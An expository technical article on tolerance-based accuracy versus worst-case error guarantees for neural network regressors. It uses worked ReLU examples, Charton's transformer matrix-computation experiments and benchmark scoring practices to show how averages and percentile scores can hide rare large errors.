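# Tolerance-Based Accuracy and Worst-Case Error Guarantees for Neural Network Regressors

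## Two different claims about a regressor's accuracy

A neural network regressor is a neural network that outputs one or more real numbers, such as a temperature, a force or the eigenvalues of a matrix, whereas a classifier outputs a label. Engineers and scientists often train a regressor to replace an existing but slow calculation. Its accuracy then has a definite meaning, because anyone can run the slow calculation and compare the results. People describe this accuracy in two ways. One is the share of test predictions that fall within some tolerance of the correct value, say 5 percent. The other is an upper bound on the error over all permitted inputs. The two are easy to confuse, but a network can do almost perfectly on the first measure and very badly on the second.

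*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a feedforward network, in which affine maps alternate with activation functions. An affine map multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output is therefore made of connected straight segments, and the weights and biases determine where the segments meet and how steep they are.

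Write f̂ for the network and f for the reference function, meaning whatever supplies the correct answer: a formula, a solver, a simulator. At an input x the two basic errors are

- absolute error: e(x) = |f̂(x) − f(x)|
- relative error: r(x) = |f̂(x) − f(x)| / |f(x)|, provided f(x) is not zero.

If the output is a vector or a matrix, a norm (a measure of overall size) replaces the absolute value.

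A claim about a network's error must also specify the inputs, either as a set or as a probability distribution. The set of admissible inputs, X, contains every input on which anyone may use the network. Unlike X, the test distribution, D, specifies how often each kind of input occurs in testing.

The familiar averages belong with D. For N test inputs x₁, …, x_N, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are

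MAE = (1/N) Σ e(xᵢ)  and  RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ e(xᵢ)²].

The second measure squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight. Both measures estimate an average over the whole of D from a sample. Jiao and colleagues distinguish empirical risk (the average loss on the sample) from population risk (the expected loss over the distribution).

*Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of D matters. It deals with curves that rise and then level off. Most of the input range is plateau, so an RMSE over the whole range mostly measures accuracy on the plateau and is barely affected by mistakes on the rise, which is the part of interest. The paper measures error along the rise instead.

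### Tolerance accuracy

Choose a tolerance τ, the largest relative error at which a prediction still counts as correct. The tolerance accuracy is

A(τ) = P( r(x) ≤ τ ), with x drawn from D.

As a function of τ, this is the cumulative distribution function of the relative error, and a single score is its value at one τ. Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, proposed plotting the whole function, with the tolerance on one axis and the percentage of points within it on the other. They used absolute or squared error, but the same construction works for relative error. *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs* (2020) notes that such curves assume errors in either direction matter equally. The same assumption applies to r(x), because the absolute value drops the sign.

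So A(τ) is a percentile statistic. If A(5%) = 0.99, the 99th percentile of the relative error is at most 5 percent. The score does not depend on how large the errors are on the remaining 1 percent of inputs, so a prediction off by 6 percent lowers it as much as one off by a factor of sixty.

*Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) gives a typical use. Charton trained transformers to carry out matrix calculations, with a standard numerical package as the reference function. A prediction P of the correct output O counted as correct at tolerance τ if ‖P − O‖ < τ‖O‖, and each evaluation used 10,000 fresh random matrices. One model for the eigenvalues of 5×5 symmetric matrices scored 100 percent at tolerances of 5 and 2 percent, 98.6 percent at 1 percent and 73.0 percent at 0.5 percent. All four scores come from the same network and the same error distribution, so a score means very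 little without its tolerance.

A number of this kind can be useful. *Echofilter* (2022) describes a network that draws boundary lines in echosounder recordings from tidal channels, which an analyst then corrects. The share of the network's output within 0.5 or 1.0 metres of the target line is a crude estimate of how much the analyst can leave uncorrected, which a mean error would not provide. Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, argue more generally against relying on the mean. Even if errors are normally distributed, a mean absolute error of 2 kcal/mol is compatible with a 95th percentile of absolute error anywhere from about 2 to 5 kcal/mol, depending on how much of the error is constant bias and how much is scatter.

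They also consider a stricter rule, which accepts only methods whose largest error is below the threshold. They reject it because most methods in their field have large errors for some systems, so hardly any would qualify. They conclude that one has to accept some risk. That seems right for a chemist choosing among approximations, but it does not carry over to every other use.

### Worst-case error

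The worst-case error is the supremum of the error over the admissible inputs:

E = sup e(x) over all x in X, and for relative error R = sup r(x) over all x in X.

The supremum is the smallest number that no error exceeds. If X is closed and bounded and the error varies continuously, some input attains the supremum, so it is also the maximum. The definition doesn't involve probability, so a very rare input counts as much as a common one.

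Control engineers tend to need this quantity. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, discusses networks that replace a control law that takes a lot of computation. To guarantee that the controlled system stays stable and within its limits, the designer needs a bound on the gap between the exact law and the network, and Bemporad warns that a low mean squared error does not imply such a bound. The same need arises whenever another program calls the network. *Learning task-specific predictive models for scientific computing* (2025) bounds the error in an algorithm's final output by the network's maximum error on the inputs that the algorithm passes to it. Those inputs need not resemble random draws from D.

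Approximation theory routinely uses the worst-case error, which can mislead readers about trained networks. For example, Yarotsky (2016) proves in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* that for any sufficiently smooth function, there are weights with which a ReLU network of a certain size matches the function to within ε everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that training finds those weights, so a guarantee for a particular trained network needs a proof about that network.

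### What follows from what

Suppose someone has proved that r(x) ≤ τ for every x in X. Then A(τ) = 1 for the test distribution and every other distribution on X, because no input in X fails. However, a proven bound of 10 percent shows only that A(10%) = 1 and does not determine A(5%), so an accuracy score is still needed if typical behaviour matters.

The converse fails for two reasons. The first is that accuracy is measured on a sample. A measured 100 percent means that none of the N tested inputs failed, but it only estimates A(τ), which is a probability over all of D. Charton's 10,000 matrices are a respectable test, but they are a tiny fraction of the matrices he could have drawn.

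The second gap comes from the distribution. Even if A(τ) were exactly 1, failing inputs could still exist wherever D places no probability. They can't exist if the error is continuous and D gives some probability, however small, to every region of X. Any failing input would then be surrounded by a neighbourhood of failing inputs with positive probability, so A(τ) would be below 1. But this argument needs A(τ) to equal 1 exactly, which no finite test can establish.

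What a test does supply is a floor. The largest error among the tested inputs, the observed maximum, cannot exceed the worst-case error, and a proven bound cannot lie below it:

observed maximum ≤ worst-case error ≤ proven bound.

More testing can raise the left-hand number but never lower it. If the two outer numbers are close, the worst-case error is known well enough for practical purposes. If only the left-hand number is known, the true value could be larger by any amount.

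### A network with a spike

A network small enough to write down can show how far apart the two measures can be. Let the admissible inputs be the interval [0,1], let D be uniform on it, and let the reference function be f(x) = 1 + x. All correct answers lie between 1 and 2, so computing relative error never requires dividing by a number near zero.

The network equals f except for a narrow triangular bump. Yarotsky builds a "tooth" of height 1 over the interval [0,1] from three ReLUs, with the formula 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) + 2ReLU(x − 1). Squeezing this tooth into a base of width 0.00001 that starts at 0.3 gives

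bump(x) = 200,000 × [ReLU(x − a) − 2ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b)],

with a = 0.3, b = 0.30001 and m = 0.300005, the midpoint. From left to right it works as follows. Below a all three terms are zero. Between a and m only the first is active, and the bump climbs at slope 200,000 over a distance of 0.000005, which brings it to exactly 1. At m the second term switches on and turns the slope to −200,000, so the bump is back at zero when x reaches b. There the third term switches on, the slopes cancel, and the bump stays at zero from then on.

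On [0,1] the function 1 + x is the same as 1 + ReLU(x). The complete network is therefore

f̂(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) + bump(x),

an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of four units. Its error is the bump itself, so every measure follows from the geometry of a triangle.

| Measure, for inputs uniform on [0,1] | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs with no error at all | 99.999% |
| Tolerance accuracy at 5% | about 99.999% |
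| Mean absolute error | 0.000005 |
| Root mean squared error | about 0.0018 |
| Worst absolute error | 1 |
| Worst relative error | about 77% |

The mean absolute error is the area of the triangle, 0.5 × 0.00001 × 1 = 0.000005. The correct answer there is roughly 1.3, so a prediction fails the 5 percent tolerance where the bump exceeds about 0.065, which is on 93.5 percent of the triangle's base. The error is largest at x = 0.300005, where the correct answer is 1.300005 and the network returns 2.300005.

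For a spike of height h and base w, the mean absolute error is hw/2, the root mean squared error is h√(w/3), and the share of failing inputs is at most w. Shrinking w drives all three towards zero while the worst absolute error stays at h, so the gap between average and worst-case error can be made arbitrarily large. The spike's slope is 2h/w, so limiting how steep the network can be would rule out the narrowest spikes. A straight line cannot contain a spike. Pernot and Savin fit the line 1 + 2.75x to the curve (1 + x)² on the same interval. Its mean absolute error works out at about 0.10 and its worst at 0.25, a ratio of about 2.5, compared with 200,000 for the earlier spike.

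The score also depends on where the inputs fall. If they are drawn uniformly from the base of the bump instead of from [0,1], the same network's accuracy at 5 percent tolerance drops from 99.999 percent to 6.5 percent. Inputs need not land there by chance. The true function never exceeds 2 on [0,1], but the network's output at the tip of the bump is about 2.3, so a program that exactly maximizes the network's output over [0,1] will always pick the tip.

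The spike is placed by hand, and gradient descent has no particular reason to produce weights of 200,000, but trained networks do show milder versions. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of a wavy one-dimensional function. The network's average absolute error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. The theoretical part of their paper puts the spike in the reference function instead. That spike is zero at every sampled point, so no training method could learn of it from the samples. The error is the difference between the network and the reference function, so a spike in either one has the same effect on its size.

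### The order of work

With a real regressor, nobody knows beforehand whether there is a spike, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. The first is to score the network at a stated tolerance on a stated distribution. The second is to inspect the failures, because the score leaves out their sizes and locations, which the same test run provides. The third is to bound how frequent failures could still be, given the sample size. For the spike, a random test would have to be very large before it was likely to include even one failing input. The fourth is to search deliberately for bad inputs, using an optimiser that pushes the error up. Finding one input that violates a claimed bound refutes it, but finding none leaves the question open. Establishing the bound requires a proof, which is possible in principle for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear, though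 the computation needed grows quickly with the size of the network.

The decision comes last, and not every use needs all the steps. Someone who wants to know how much echosounder output an analyst will have to redraw can stop after the third step, but the designer of a controller that must stay within its limits usually has to continue.

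## Computing a tolerance-based accuracy

Computing A(τ) requires several choices, some of which change the score a great deal: the reference answer, the norm, the tolerance, the treatment of outputs that have several parts or cannot be read, the test distribution and the number of test inputs. Charton's matrix experiments, which use 10,000 random matrices per test, are an example. In most tasks, he adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and correct entries, divides by the sum of the absolute correct entries, and counts how often the result is below 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 percent. His scores date from 2021, but *Approximating Matrix Functions with Deep Neural Networks and Transformers* (Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia, 2026) applies a close copy of his protocol to operations such as the matrix exponential.

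### The reference answer

The error in the reference answers should be much smaller than the tolerance. This is true when a numerical package inverts a well-behaved 5×5 matrix to ten digits and the tolerance is 0.5 percent, but it may not be true when the answers are measured. Bi and Bennett point out that most regression data contain experimental and measurement error, and they count this in favour of scoring with a tolerance. But if the reference answers may be off by 1 percent, a score measured at a 2 percent tolerance could fall anywhere between roughly the true scores at 1 percent and 3 percent.

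Some problems have more than one correct answer. If v is an eigenvector of a matrix, so is −v, and a network can correctly return one when the package returns the other. Charton therefore checks whether the predicted eigenvalues and eigenvectors together reproduce the input matrix, instead of comparing the eigenvectors to stored ones.

A matrix has only one inverse, so here both kinds of check are possible, and they give different scores. The first compares the network's prediction P with the true inverse M⁻¹ of the input matrix M. The second multiplies P by M and compares the product with the identity matrix. At a 5 percent tolerance, the same 5×5 inversion model scores 98.2 percent when Charton uses the first check and 89.6 percent when he uses the second. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, found almost the same gap on 50,000 test matrices, with scores of 98.2 and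 89.0 percent.

A small example shows where the gap comes from. Let M be the 2×2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 10 and 0.1, so its inverse has diagonal entries 0.1 and 10. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 and 10 for those entries.

- Against the true inverse, the difference is 0.1 and the correct entries sum to 10.1, so the error is about 1 percent.
- The product PM has 2 and 1 on the diagonal. It differs from the identity by 1, and the entries of the identity sum to 2, so the error is 50 percent.

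The network got a small entry of the inverse badly wrong. This hardly affects a sum dominated by the 10, but multiplying by M magnifies the error. The effect can be large when the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, here 100) is large.

Which check to use depends on what the inverse is for. If it is used to solve Mx = b by computing Pb, the error in the solution is Pb − x = (PM − I)x, so the check should compare PM with I. In the example, with b = (1, 0), the correct solution is (0.1, 0) and the network's is (0.2, 0). If the entries of the inverse are the final result, comparing them directly makes more sense.

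A report should include the full formula for whichever check it uses. Charton's 2021 paper writes the product test as though the identity matrix I had norm 1, but under the paper's own norm, the sum of absolute entries, the 5×5 identity has norm 5. At a 5 percent tolerance, the entries of PM may therefore differ from those of I by a total of 0.25 if the difference is divided by the norm of I, but by only 0.05 if it is not. The 2022 paper includes the division in its formula.

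### The norm

The sum of absolute entries is called the L1 norm. Two common alternatives are the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and the maximum norm (the largest absolute entry). Charton rejects both because they favour models that get the largest entries right. With eigenvalues, a model can therefore score well by predicting the largest ones, which is easier than predicting them all.

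Take a matrix with eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a network that predicts 10, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2. Four of the five are 20 percent too high. The relative error of the whole list is

- 0.8/14, or 5.7 percent, in the L1 norm
- 0.4/10.2, or 3.9 percent, in the L2 norm
- 0.2/10, or 2 percent, in the maximum norm.

At a 5 percent tolerance the prediction fails under L1 and passes under the other two.

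The L1 norm reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The correct values here sum to 14, which allows a total error of 0.7, so a network could return 0.35 for one of the small eigenvalues and still pass. If every entry matters, one has to test each separately.

### The tolerance

Charton's networks represent numbers with three significant digits, which limits how tight a tolerance makes sense. Rounding 1.0049 to 1.00 introduces a relative error of nearly 0.5 percent, whereas rounding 9.994 to 9.99 introduces only 0.04 percent. At a tolerance of 0.5 percent, rounding alone can therefore account for almost all of the allowed error in a number that begins with 1.00.

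Within that limit, the choice of τ greatly affects the accuracy. In the table below, the inversion scores are Charton's and the rest come from Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia. P10, B1999 and FP15 are schemes for encoding a number as the symbols that a transformer reads and writes. P10 uses separate symbols for the sign and each digit, B1999 combines the sign and digits into one symbol followed by an exponent, and FP15 uses a single symbol for the whole number.

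| Task | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 5×5 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 24.7 |
| Exponential, 3×3, B1999 | 99.58 | 74.54 | 24.79 | 2.46 |
| Logarithm, 3×3, P10 | 93.09 | 86.56 | 74.96 | 46.92 |
| Logarithm, 3×3, B1999 | 93.02 | 79.41 | 55.68 | 19.34 |
| Sign, 3×3, FP15 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 88.41 | 67.52 |

The inversion model is 90 percent accurate or 25 percent accurate, depending on the tolerance. The matrix exponential changes even more, going from nearly perfect at 5 percent to nearly useless at 0.5 percent, which moves it from the best score in the table to the worst. The two encodings for the logarithm are indistinguishable at 5 percent, but at 0.5 percent P10 succeeds more than twice as often as B1999.

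Scores at several tolerances also show roughly how large the errors are. For the inversion model, subtracting neighbouring columns shows that the error is between 2 and 5 percent for 8.2 percent of matrices, between 1 and 2 percent for 21.8 percent, and between 0.5 and 1 percent for 35.3 percent. For another 10 percent, the error exceeds 5 percent, but the table doesn't show by how much. For the sign of 5×5 matrices with the P1000 encoding, Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia's model scores 1.89 percent at all four tolerances, so its predictions are either within 0.5 percent of the answer or off by at least 5 percent.

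These are good reasons to publish the whole curve of A(τ) against τ. Drawing it requires no further runs of the network, only sorting the N errors from smallest to largest and plotting the i-th at height i/N. For absolute errors, Bi and Bennett show that the area above the curve approximates the mean error. For the best model in their industrial example, the area was 0.2209 and the mean error was 0.2215. Publishing the curve therefore also gives readers the approximate mean error, which isn't enough on its own to reconstruct the curve.

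The curve reaches 100 percent at the largest error in the test, so a full plot also shows the observed maximum. Bi and Bennett cut their plots off at the largest error made by a constant prediction, to keep the curves of good models readable. That is sensible for comparing models, but it can hide the largest errors from readers who are concerned about them. A logarithmic axis for τ can usually show these errors while keeping the curves readable.

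If there is space to report accuracy at only one tolerance, the tester should choose that tolerance based on the intended use, before seeing the results.

### Outputs with several parts, and outputs that cannot be read

With a norm, a whole matrix passes or fails as one. When the outputs are different quantities, such as temperature and pressure, adding their errors makes little sense, so each needs its own tolerance, and the results then have to be combined. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on long data analyses, gives a point only if every required field is correct. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 403 Earth-science tasks for language models with access to scientific tools, averages over the fields instead.

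The average accuracy across outputs can be much higher than the share of cases in which every output is within tolerance. If each of five outputs is within tolerance 95 percent of the time, the average is 95 percent. All five are within tolerance together only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵) if their failures are independent, and 95 percent of the time if their failures always coincide. The stricter measure suits a user who needs all the outputs at once.

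Scoring the parts separately can also show which part failed. In the 2022 paper, Charton tests a model that predicts both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of a 5×5 matrix. The model passes the combined check in 92.0 percent of cases, but the eigenvalues alone are within 1 percent in 99.9 percent of cases. For 6×6 matrices, the combined score falls to 43 percent while the eigenvalues are still within 1 percent in 99.6 percent of cases, so almost all the failures come from the eigenvectors.

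Transformers generate their answer symbol by symbol, so the output may not be a valid matrix. It may have too few entries, or an exponent where a digit should be. Charton counts such outputs as wrong, which is right for a score meant to measure how often a user gets a usable answer. Excluding them would let a model score higher by producing malformed outputs on hard inputs.

An unreadable answer can be marked incorrect, but it has no error size to summarize. *ROAM-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models estimate distances, room areas and gap widths, marks unreadable answers as incorrect, computes its error summaries from the readable ones only, and states what share was readable. *CausalVerify* (2026) does something similar for statistical analyses that language models write as code. It counts code that doesn't run as a failure in the main score, and also reports the share of wrong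 answers among the analyses that did run.

Even an ordinary regressor can overflow and return "not a number", a special value that makes both r ≤ τ and r > τ false in standard floating-point arithmetic. A program that counts successes by testing r ≤ τ will correctly treat this output as a failure, but one that counts failures by testing r > τ will treat it as a success.

### The test inputs

In his 2022 paper, Charton trained models to find eigenvalues and tested each on seven distributions of symmetric 5×5 matrices. The obvious way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw the entries independently, which gives eigenvalues that roughly follow a semicircle-shaped distribution. A model trained on such matrices scored 100 percent on new ones of the same kind, 34 percent on matrices with uniformly distributed eigenvalues, and 0 percent on one family with only positive eigenvalues. A model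 trained on matrices with eigenvalues from a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often, scored 100 percent on all seven.

So "100 percent accurate on random 5×5 symmetric matrices" describes both models, but only one works on matrices from other distributions. A broad training set does not always help this much. When Charton trained a model on the Laplace distribution to invert symmetric matrices, its score ranged from 7 to 76 percent depending on the test distribution. If users' inputs might come from several sources, it is better to report a score for each, because a combined score depends on an arbitrary choice of proportions.

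Better-chosen training data also accounts for much of the progress since 2021. For 10×10 symmetric matrices, the best models in the original paper reached 25 percent accuracy after 360 million training examples. Charton later reached 100 percent with 12.9 to 23.1 million examples, using the Laplace or Gaussian distribution and more layers. High precision has been harder to achieve. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) measured standard transformers by mean squared error and found that their precision levels off a million times worse than computer arithmetic allows, and declines further away from the training distribution. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia's results at 0.5 percent are consistent with this finding.

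The number of test inputs is often the easiest choice, because one can generate as many fresh inputs as needed if the reference function is fast to compute, as it is for small matrices. With 10,000 inputs and a score near 90 percent, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most comparisons. That sample is small for studying the failures of a very good network, however, because a score of 99.9 percent leaves only ten failures to examine.

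### When the correct answer is close to zero

Relative error divides by the correct answer, which causes trouble when that answer can be very small. A network with two hidden units shows this:

f̂(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), as an approximation of f(x) = x² on [0,1].

It consists of two straight segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.5 and 1. The absolute error is largest halfway along each segment, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, where it is 1/16. This is a decent fit for such a small network.

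The relative error looks terrible. For x between 0 and 0.5 the network returns x/2, so the relative error is

(x/2 − x²)/x² = 1/(2x) − 1,

which grows without limit as x approaches 0. At x = 0.01 the network returns 0.005 where the correct answer is 0.0001, an error of 4,900 percent, although the absolute difference is under 0.005. Solving for a relative error of at most 5 percent gives three intervals around the points where the segments meet the curve: from 0.476 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.530, and from 0.899 to 1. (The two that touch at 0.5 really make one.) Together they cover about 15.5 percent of the inputs. The worst relative error is infinite, so no finite bound on it exists to be proved.

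Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia do with 10⁻⁷, prevents division by zero but has little other effect. If the correct answer is 0, a prediction must still be within 0.000000005 of it to pass at a 5 percent tolerance. Three other remedies do change which predictions pass.

An absolute floor accepts an error of up to a fixed amount a, or τ times the correct answer if that is larger. The network's user has to choose a by deciding which differences are too small to matter. A mixed tolerance adds the two amounts instead of taking the larger. A scaled error divides each error by one fixed quantity, such as the range of all the correct answers, instead of by the individual correct answer. For the network above, with τ = 5 percent, a = 0.01 and a range of 1, the scores are as follows.

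| Rule for accepting a prediction | Share of inputs accepted |
|---|---|
| Error at most 0.05·x² (purely relative) | 15.5% |
| Error at most 0.01 or 0.05·x², whichever is larger | 17.6% |
| Error at most 0.01 + 0.05·x² | 25.3% |
| Error at most 0.05 × the range | 55.3% |

The floor changes the score only slightly, because it helps only for x below about 0.02. Most of the failures occur at larger x, where x² is no longer tiny and the straight segments fit poorly. The mixed tolerance is looser everywhere. The scaled error is the loosest criterion, both overall and for small target values. At x = 0.1, the network's output of 0.05 passes even though it is five times the correct value of 0.01.

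A floor seems the best default when relative accuracy matters over most of the range, since it changes the requirement only where the answer is small. A scaled error is better when only absolute differences matter, for instance when the output will be added to much larger numbers. Matrices cause less trouble than single numbers here, because a matrix's norm is small only if all its entries are.

Published scoring code handles this problem in several ways, and not all of them look deliberate. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test of language models on nuclear engineering, accepts numbers within 15 percent of the correct answer. Its code divides by the correct answer and skips any question that causes an error, but still counts that question in the total. If a correct answer were 0, no response could score, not even 0. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) switches to an absolute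 tolerance when the correct answer is exactly 0. This avoids dividing by zero but makes the tolerance jump, because a correct answer of 0.001 still gets a purely relative tolerance, a thousandth of the tolerance for 0.

In TerraBench, Nguyen and colleagues set the allowance for each field to the largest of an absolute tolerance, a relative tolerance times the correct answer, and a floor specific to that field. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) uses a floor only for quantities that can come near zero, and its relative tolerance, unusually, depends on how sensitive the answer is to the problem's inputs. For each answer, the paper estimates the percentage change caused by a 1 percent change in each input, and takes the largest as κ. The relative tolerance is 1 percent or 0.1·κ percent, whichever is larger. An answer with κ = 30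 gets 3 percent, because a 0.1 percent change in an input could move it that far. This is fair to someone who has rounded an intermediate result, but it relaxes the standard on the problems where errors grow fastest, so it would be a poor choice for testing whether a regressor is safe to rely on.

### Tolerances in other fields

Monocular depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance from a single image, has its own version of the score. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) gives the usual definition. The ratio for each pixel is predicted depth over true depth, or the inverse if that is larger, and δ₁ counts the pixels whose ratio is below 1.25. Two looser scores, δ₂ and δ₃, use 1.25² (about 1.56) and 1.25³ (about 1.95), so researchers routinely report three points on the curve. Each score is computed per image and then averaged over images.

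Limiting the ratio between prediction and target differs slightly from limiting the relative error. A ratio limit of 1.25 accepts predictions up to 25 percent too high but only 20 percent too low. The difference matters more at loose tolerances. A prediction of zero always has a relative error of 100 percent, so a relative tolerance of 100 percent accepts it, but no ratio limit does.

A depth score can also be a poor guide to how well a method works for a particular use. *Depth2Pose* (2026) judges depth predictions by how well they help estimate the relative position of two cameras. Methods with a high δ₁ often did well, but a high δ₁ was not necessary, because good depth values in a few regions of the image can be enough.

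Software engineers have long scored estimates of project effort with PRED(25), the percentage of projects whose estimate is within 25 percent of the actual effort. *Toward an effort estimation model for software projects integrating risk* (2015) attributes the measure to Conte and colleagues, and *Investigating Effort Prediction of Software Projects on the ISBSG Dataset* (2012) gives the customary target, a PRED(25) of at least 75. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) still uses the same formula. A model can meet this target however large its errors are on the remaining quarter of projects. That may be tolerable for planning a portfolio of projects, where some overruns are expected, but not for most physical calculations.

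Recent tests of language models use tolerances from 1 to 50 percent. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) normally allows 1 percent on mechanics problems. *CausalVerify* allows 50 percent and also recomputes its results at tolerances from 10 to 100 percent, which leaves the ranking of the models essentially unchanged. Among the analyses that ran, 27.2 percent were wrong at the 10 percent tolerance and 14.1 percent were still wrong at 100 percent. So more than half of the answers that were off by over 10 percent were off by over 100 percent, which a single score at 50 percent would not have shown.

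On TerraBench, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 22.9 percent of its answers within tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues also give partial credit for near misses. An answer off by twice its tolerance gets half credit, one off by three times its tolerance gets a quarter, and so on, which raises the same model's score to 28.4. However, an answer off by twenty times its tolerance and one off by a million times both get almost no credit. *ROAM-Bench* keeps more information about the size of the errors by dividing each absolute error by its tolerance and reporting the median. A value of 1 means the error equals the tolerance, and errors in a gap width and a room area can be compared on the same scale.

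### What recommends the measure

The main attraction of tolerance-based accuracy is that people can understand it without statistical training. Told that 90 percent of the predictions are within 5 percent of the true value, anyone who knows what the predictions are for can judge whether that is close enough. Bi and Bennett report that their industrial consulting clients found curves of accuracy against tolerance much more compelling than tables of mean squared errors.

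Tolerance-based accuracy is also stable when there are outliers. *Dataset Quality Assessment* (2017) notes that one outlying prediction can distort the mean relative error of a set of software estimates. The approximation of x² is an extreme case. Its expected relative error on [0,1] is infinite because the area under 1/(2x) near zero is infinite. The average over a test sample therefore does not converge as the sample grows, and a single input very close to 0 can dominate it. The share of predictions within 5 percent stays near 15.5 percent however many inputs one draws.

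This stability is valuable when the outliers come from faulty reference data or from dividing by tiny numbers, but when they are real mistakes by the network, a user may care about them most. Bi and Bennett describe a choice between a model that fits almost all the data loosely and one that fits closely but fails catastrophically on a few points, and say the right choice depends on the modeller's goals. The second model would score higher at a single tight tolerance.

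## How a good score hides rare large errors

Bi and Bennett describe a choice between a model that fits loosely everywhere and one that fits closely but sometimes fails badly. For example, suppose model A has a relative error of 1 percent on 95 percent of inputs and 6 percent on the rest, while model B has a relative error of 1 percent on 96 percent of inputs and 500 percent on the rest. At a tolerance of 5 percent, A scores 95 percent and B scores 96 percent. B scores higher because the score depends only on how many errors exceed the tolerance, even though B's failures are more than eighty times as large as A's.

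The score also doesn't show where the failing inputs lie or how much it would change if the inputs came from a different distribution. A user who knows these things can sometimes work around a network's failures, but the score alone isn't enough to do so.

### The size of the misses

Other summaries of the same two models give very different impressions.

| Summary of the relative error | Model A | Model B |
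|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 5% tolerance | 95% | 96% |
| Accuracy at 6% tolerance | 100% | 96% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 1.25% | 20.96% |
| Root mean square | 1.66% | 100% |
| Largest | 6% | 500% |

Raising the tolerance from 5 to 6 percent reverses the ranking, and the mean makes B's problem obvious. But the mean works here only because B fails on 4 percent of inputs, which isn't very rare. Take a model C, with an error of 0.5 percent on 99.99 percent of inputs and 1,000 percent on the remaining 0.01 percent. Its mean error is

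0.9999 × 0.5% + 0.0001 × 1,000% ≈ 0.6%.

That is half of A's mean error, although C's worst error is more than 150 times A's.

Squaring the errors before averaging gives the large ones more weight. If a share p of the inputs has an error of size M, those inputs add pM to the mean absolute error, but they make the root mean square at least √p × M. For model C, p is one in 10,000, so the large errors add only M/10,000 to the mean but make the root mean square at least M/100. The root mean square comes to about 10 percent. A root mean square much larger than the mean absolute error is a useful warning sign. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, the ratio of the two is about 1.25. For model C it is about 17, which is possible only if a few errors are far larger than the others.

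Model C's root mean square error of 10 percent is still far below its largest error of 1,000 percent. A model with an error of 10,000 percent on one input in a million could have the same root mean square. A root mean square of s does limit how common large errors are, since at most a share (s/M)² of the inputs can have an error of M or more. Averaging higher powers of the error gives figures closer to the worst case. For model C, the fourth root of the mean fourth power is about 100 percent, and the tenth root of the mean tenth power is about 400 percent. All these figures assume that the whole error distribution is known. On a test sample with none of C's failing inputs, they would all be 0.5 percent.

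Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022), in *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, argue against relying on percentile statistics alone. An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, and a machine-learned one replaces a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculation. They compare a potential that performs reasonably everywhere with one that performs extremely well on 90 percent of the data points and poorly on the other 10 percent. The second has the lower median error, but they consider it much worse, because a potential that gets a physically relevant region badly wrong is not valid at all.

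Morrow and colleagues invented the two potentials and generated the errors with a random number generator, so their example is an argument, not an experimental result. The argument applies directly to tolerance accuracy, which is also a percentile statistic, but it depends on the failures being real and relevant. They object only to using such statistics on their own, and recommend plotting the whole error distribution.

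### Where the failures lie

If a network's failures all occur in one recognisable region, a user can avoid that region. In his 2021 paper, Charton looked for such a pattern in his best model for inverting 5×5 matrices. He tested it on 10,000 newly generated matrices, where it scored 89.6 percent at a 5 percent tolerance, and compared the successes with the failures. The condition number of the input matrix was below 51.5 for 98 percent of the correct predictions and above 51.5 for 98 percent of the failures.

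This happens because, as the previous section explained, multiplying a predicted inverse by the input matrix, as Charton's main check does, can magnify the inverse's error. If the size of a matrix is measured by how much it can stretch a vector, the relative error grows by at most a factor of the condition number. At a condition number of 50, a 0.1 percent error in the inverse can become a 5 percent error in the product.

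Charton goes too far in attributing the failures to mathematical limits that apply to every numerical algorithm, and not to the architecture or the training. Standard software works with about 16 significant digits and loses roughly three of them when the condition number is 640, but Charton's networks read and write only three digits. He himself suggests training with higher precision as a possible improvement.

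In a larger test in Charton's 2022 paper, the condition number separated successes from failures less cleanly. Across 50,000 matrices, it averaged 15.8 for the successes and 640.5 for the failures. With a cut-off of 62, 99.0 percent of the successes fell below it, but only 89.8 percent of the failures fell above it. The model failed on 11 percent of the matrices, or about 5,500, so some 560 failures would have been classed as safe.

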